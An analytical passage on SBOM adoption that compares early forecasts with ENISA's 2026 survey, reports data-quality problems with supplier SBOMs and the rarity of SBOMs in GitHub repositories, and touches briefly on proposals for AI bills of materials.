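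Use of software bills of materials (SBOMs) has grown more slowly than early forecasts suggested. The Linux Foundation's infographic *State of Software Bill of Materials* reported that 47% of surveyed organisations used SBOMs and forecast that 78% would in 2022 and 88% in 2023. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed organisations at the end of 2025 for its *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026). According to CADE's *ENISA report finds Cyber Resilience Act driving SBOM adoption across Europe*, 78% had started to implement SBOMs, but 44% were still running a pilot or using them on a limited basis. If the 44% are part of the 78%, only about a third had gone further. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but the forecast for 2023 was probably much too high.

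ENISA concludes that the Cyber Resilience Act has accelerated SBOM adoption, more than a year before the Act's SBOM duty begins. Supporters of an early AIBOM mandate could cite this as evidence that a legal deadline works. But suppliers already had two established SBOM formats and an agreed list of basic fields when the EU wrote its rule, so this doesn't refute Friedman and Leiserson's warning about fragmentation.

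Producing SBOMs seems to have become easier than obtaining good ones from suppliers. Help Net Security's *Software supply chains are heading for a transparency test* reports from the ENISA survey that 39% of respondents generate SBOMs while building their software, the most common approach. ThreatCluster's *SBOM Adoption in 2026*, which summarises a post by the security company Aikido, gives figures that appear to come from the same survey. Only 29% of organisations received comprehensive SBOMs from their suppliers, 60% had problems with data quality, and 58% struggled to match components to vulnerabilities. These figures deserve some caution because they are second-hand and come from a company that sells SBOM tools. In the RedMonk interview, which was sponsored by a company he advises, Friedman says that firms that used to sell only SBOM tools have moved into other products because "the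 point is not to have the SBOM, it's to use the SBOM".

Open-source projects rarely publish SBOMs in their code repositories. SESAM's *Beyond just a list of dependencies* describes a search of 26,823 GitHub repositories for SBOMs kept as a matter of policy. Only about 150 (0.56%) had one. Other projects may have delivered SBOMs with their releases or generated them on request, so the true rate of use is probably higher. Of the 620 SBOM files found, 336 were in SPDX and 284 in CycloneDX. None used SPDX 3.0, the version with the AI fields.
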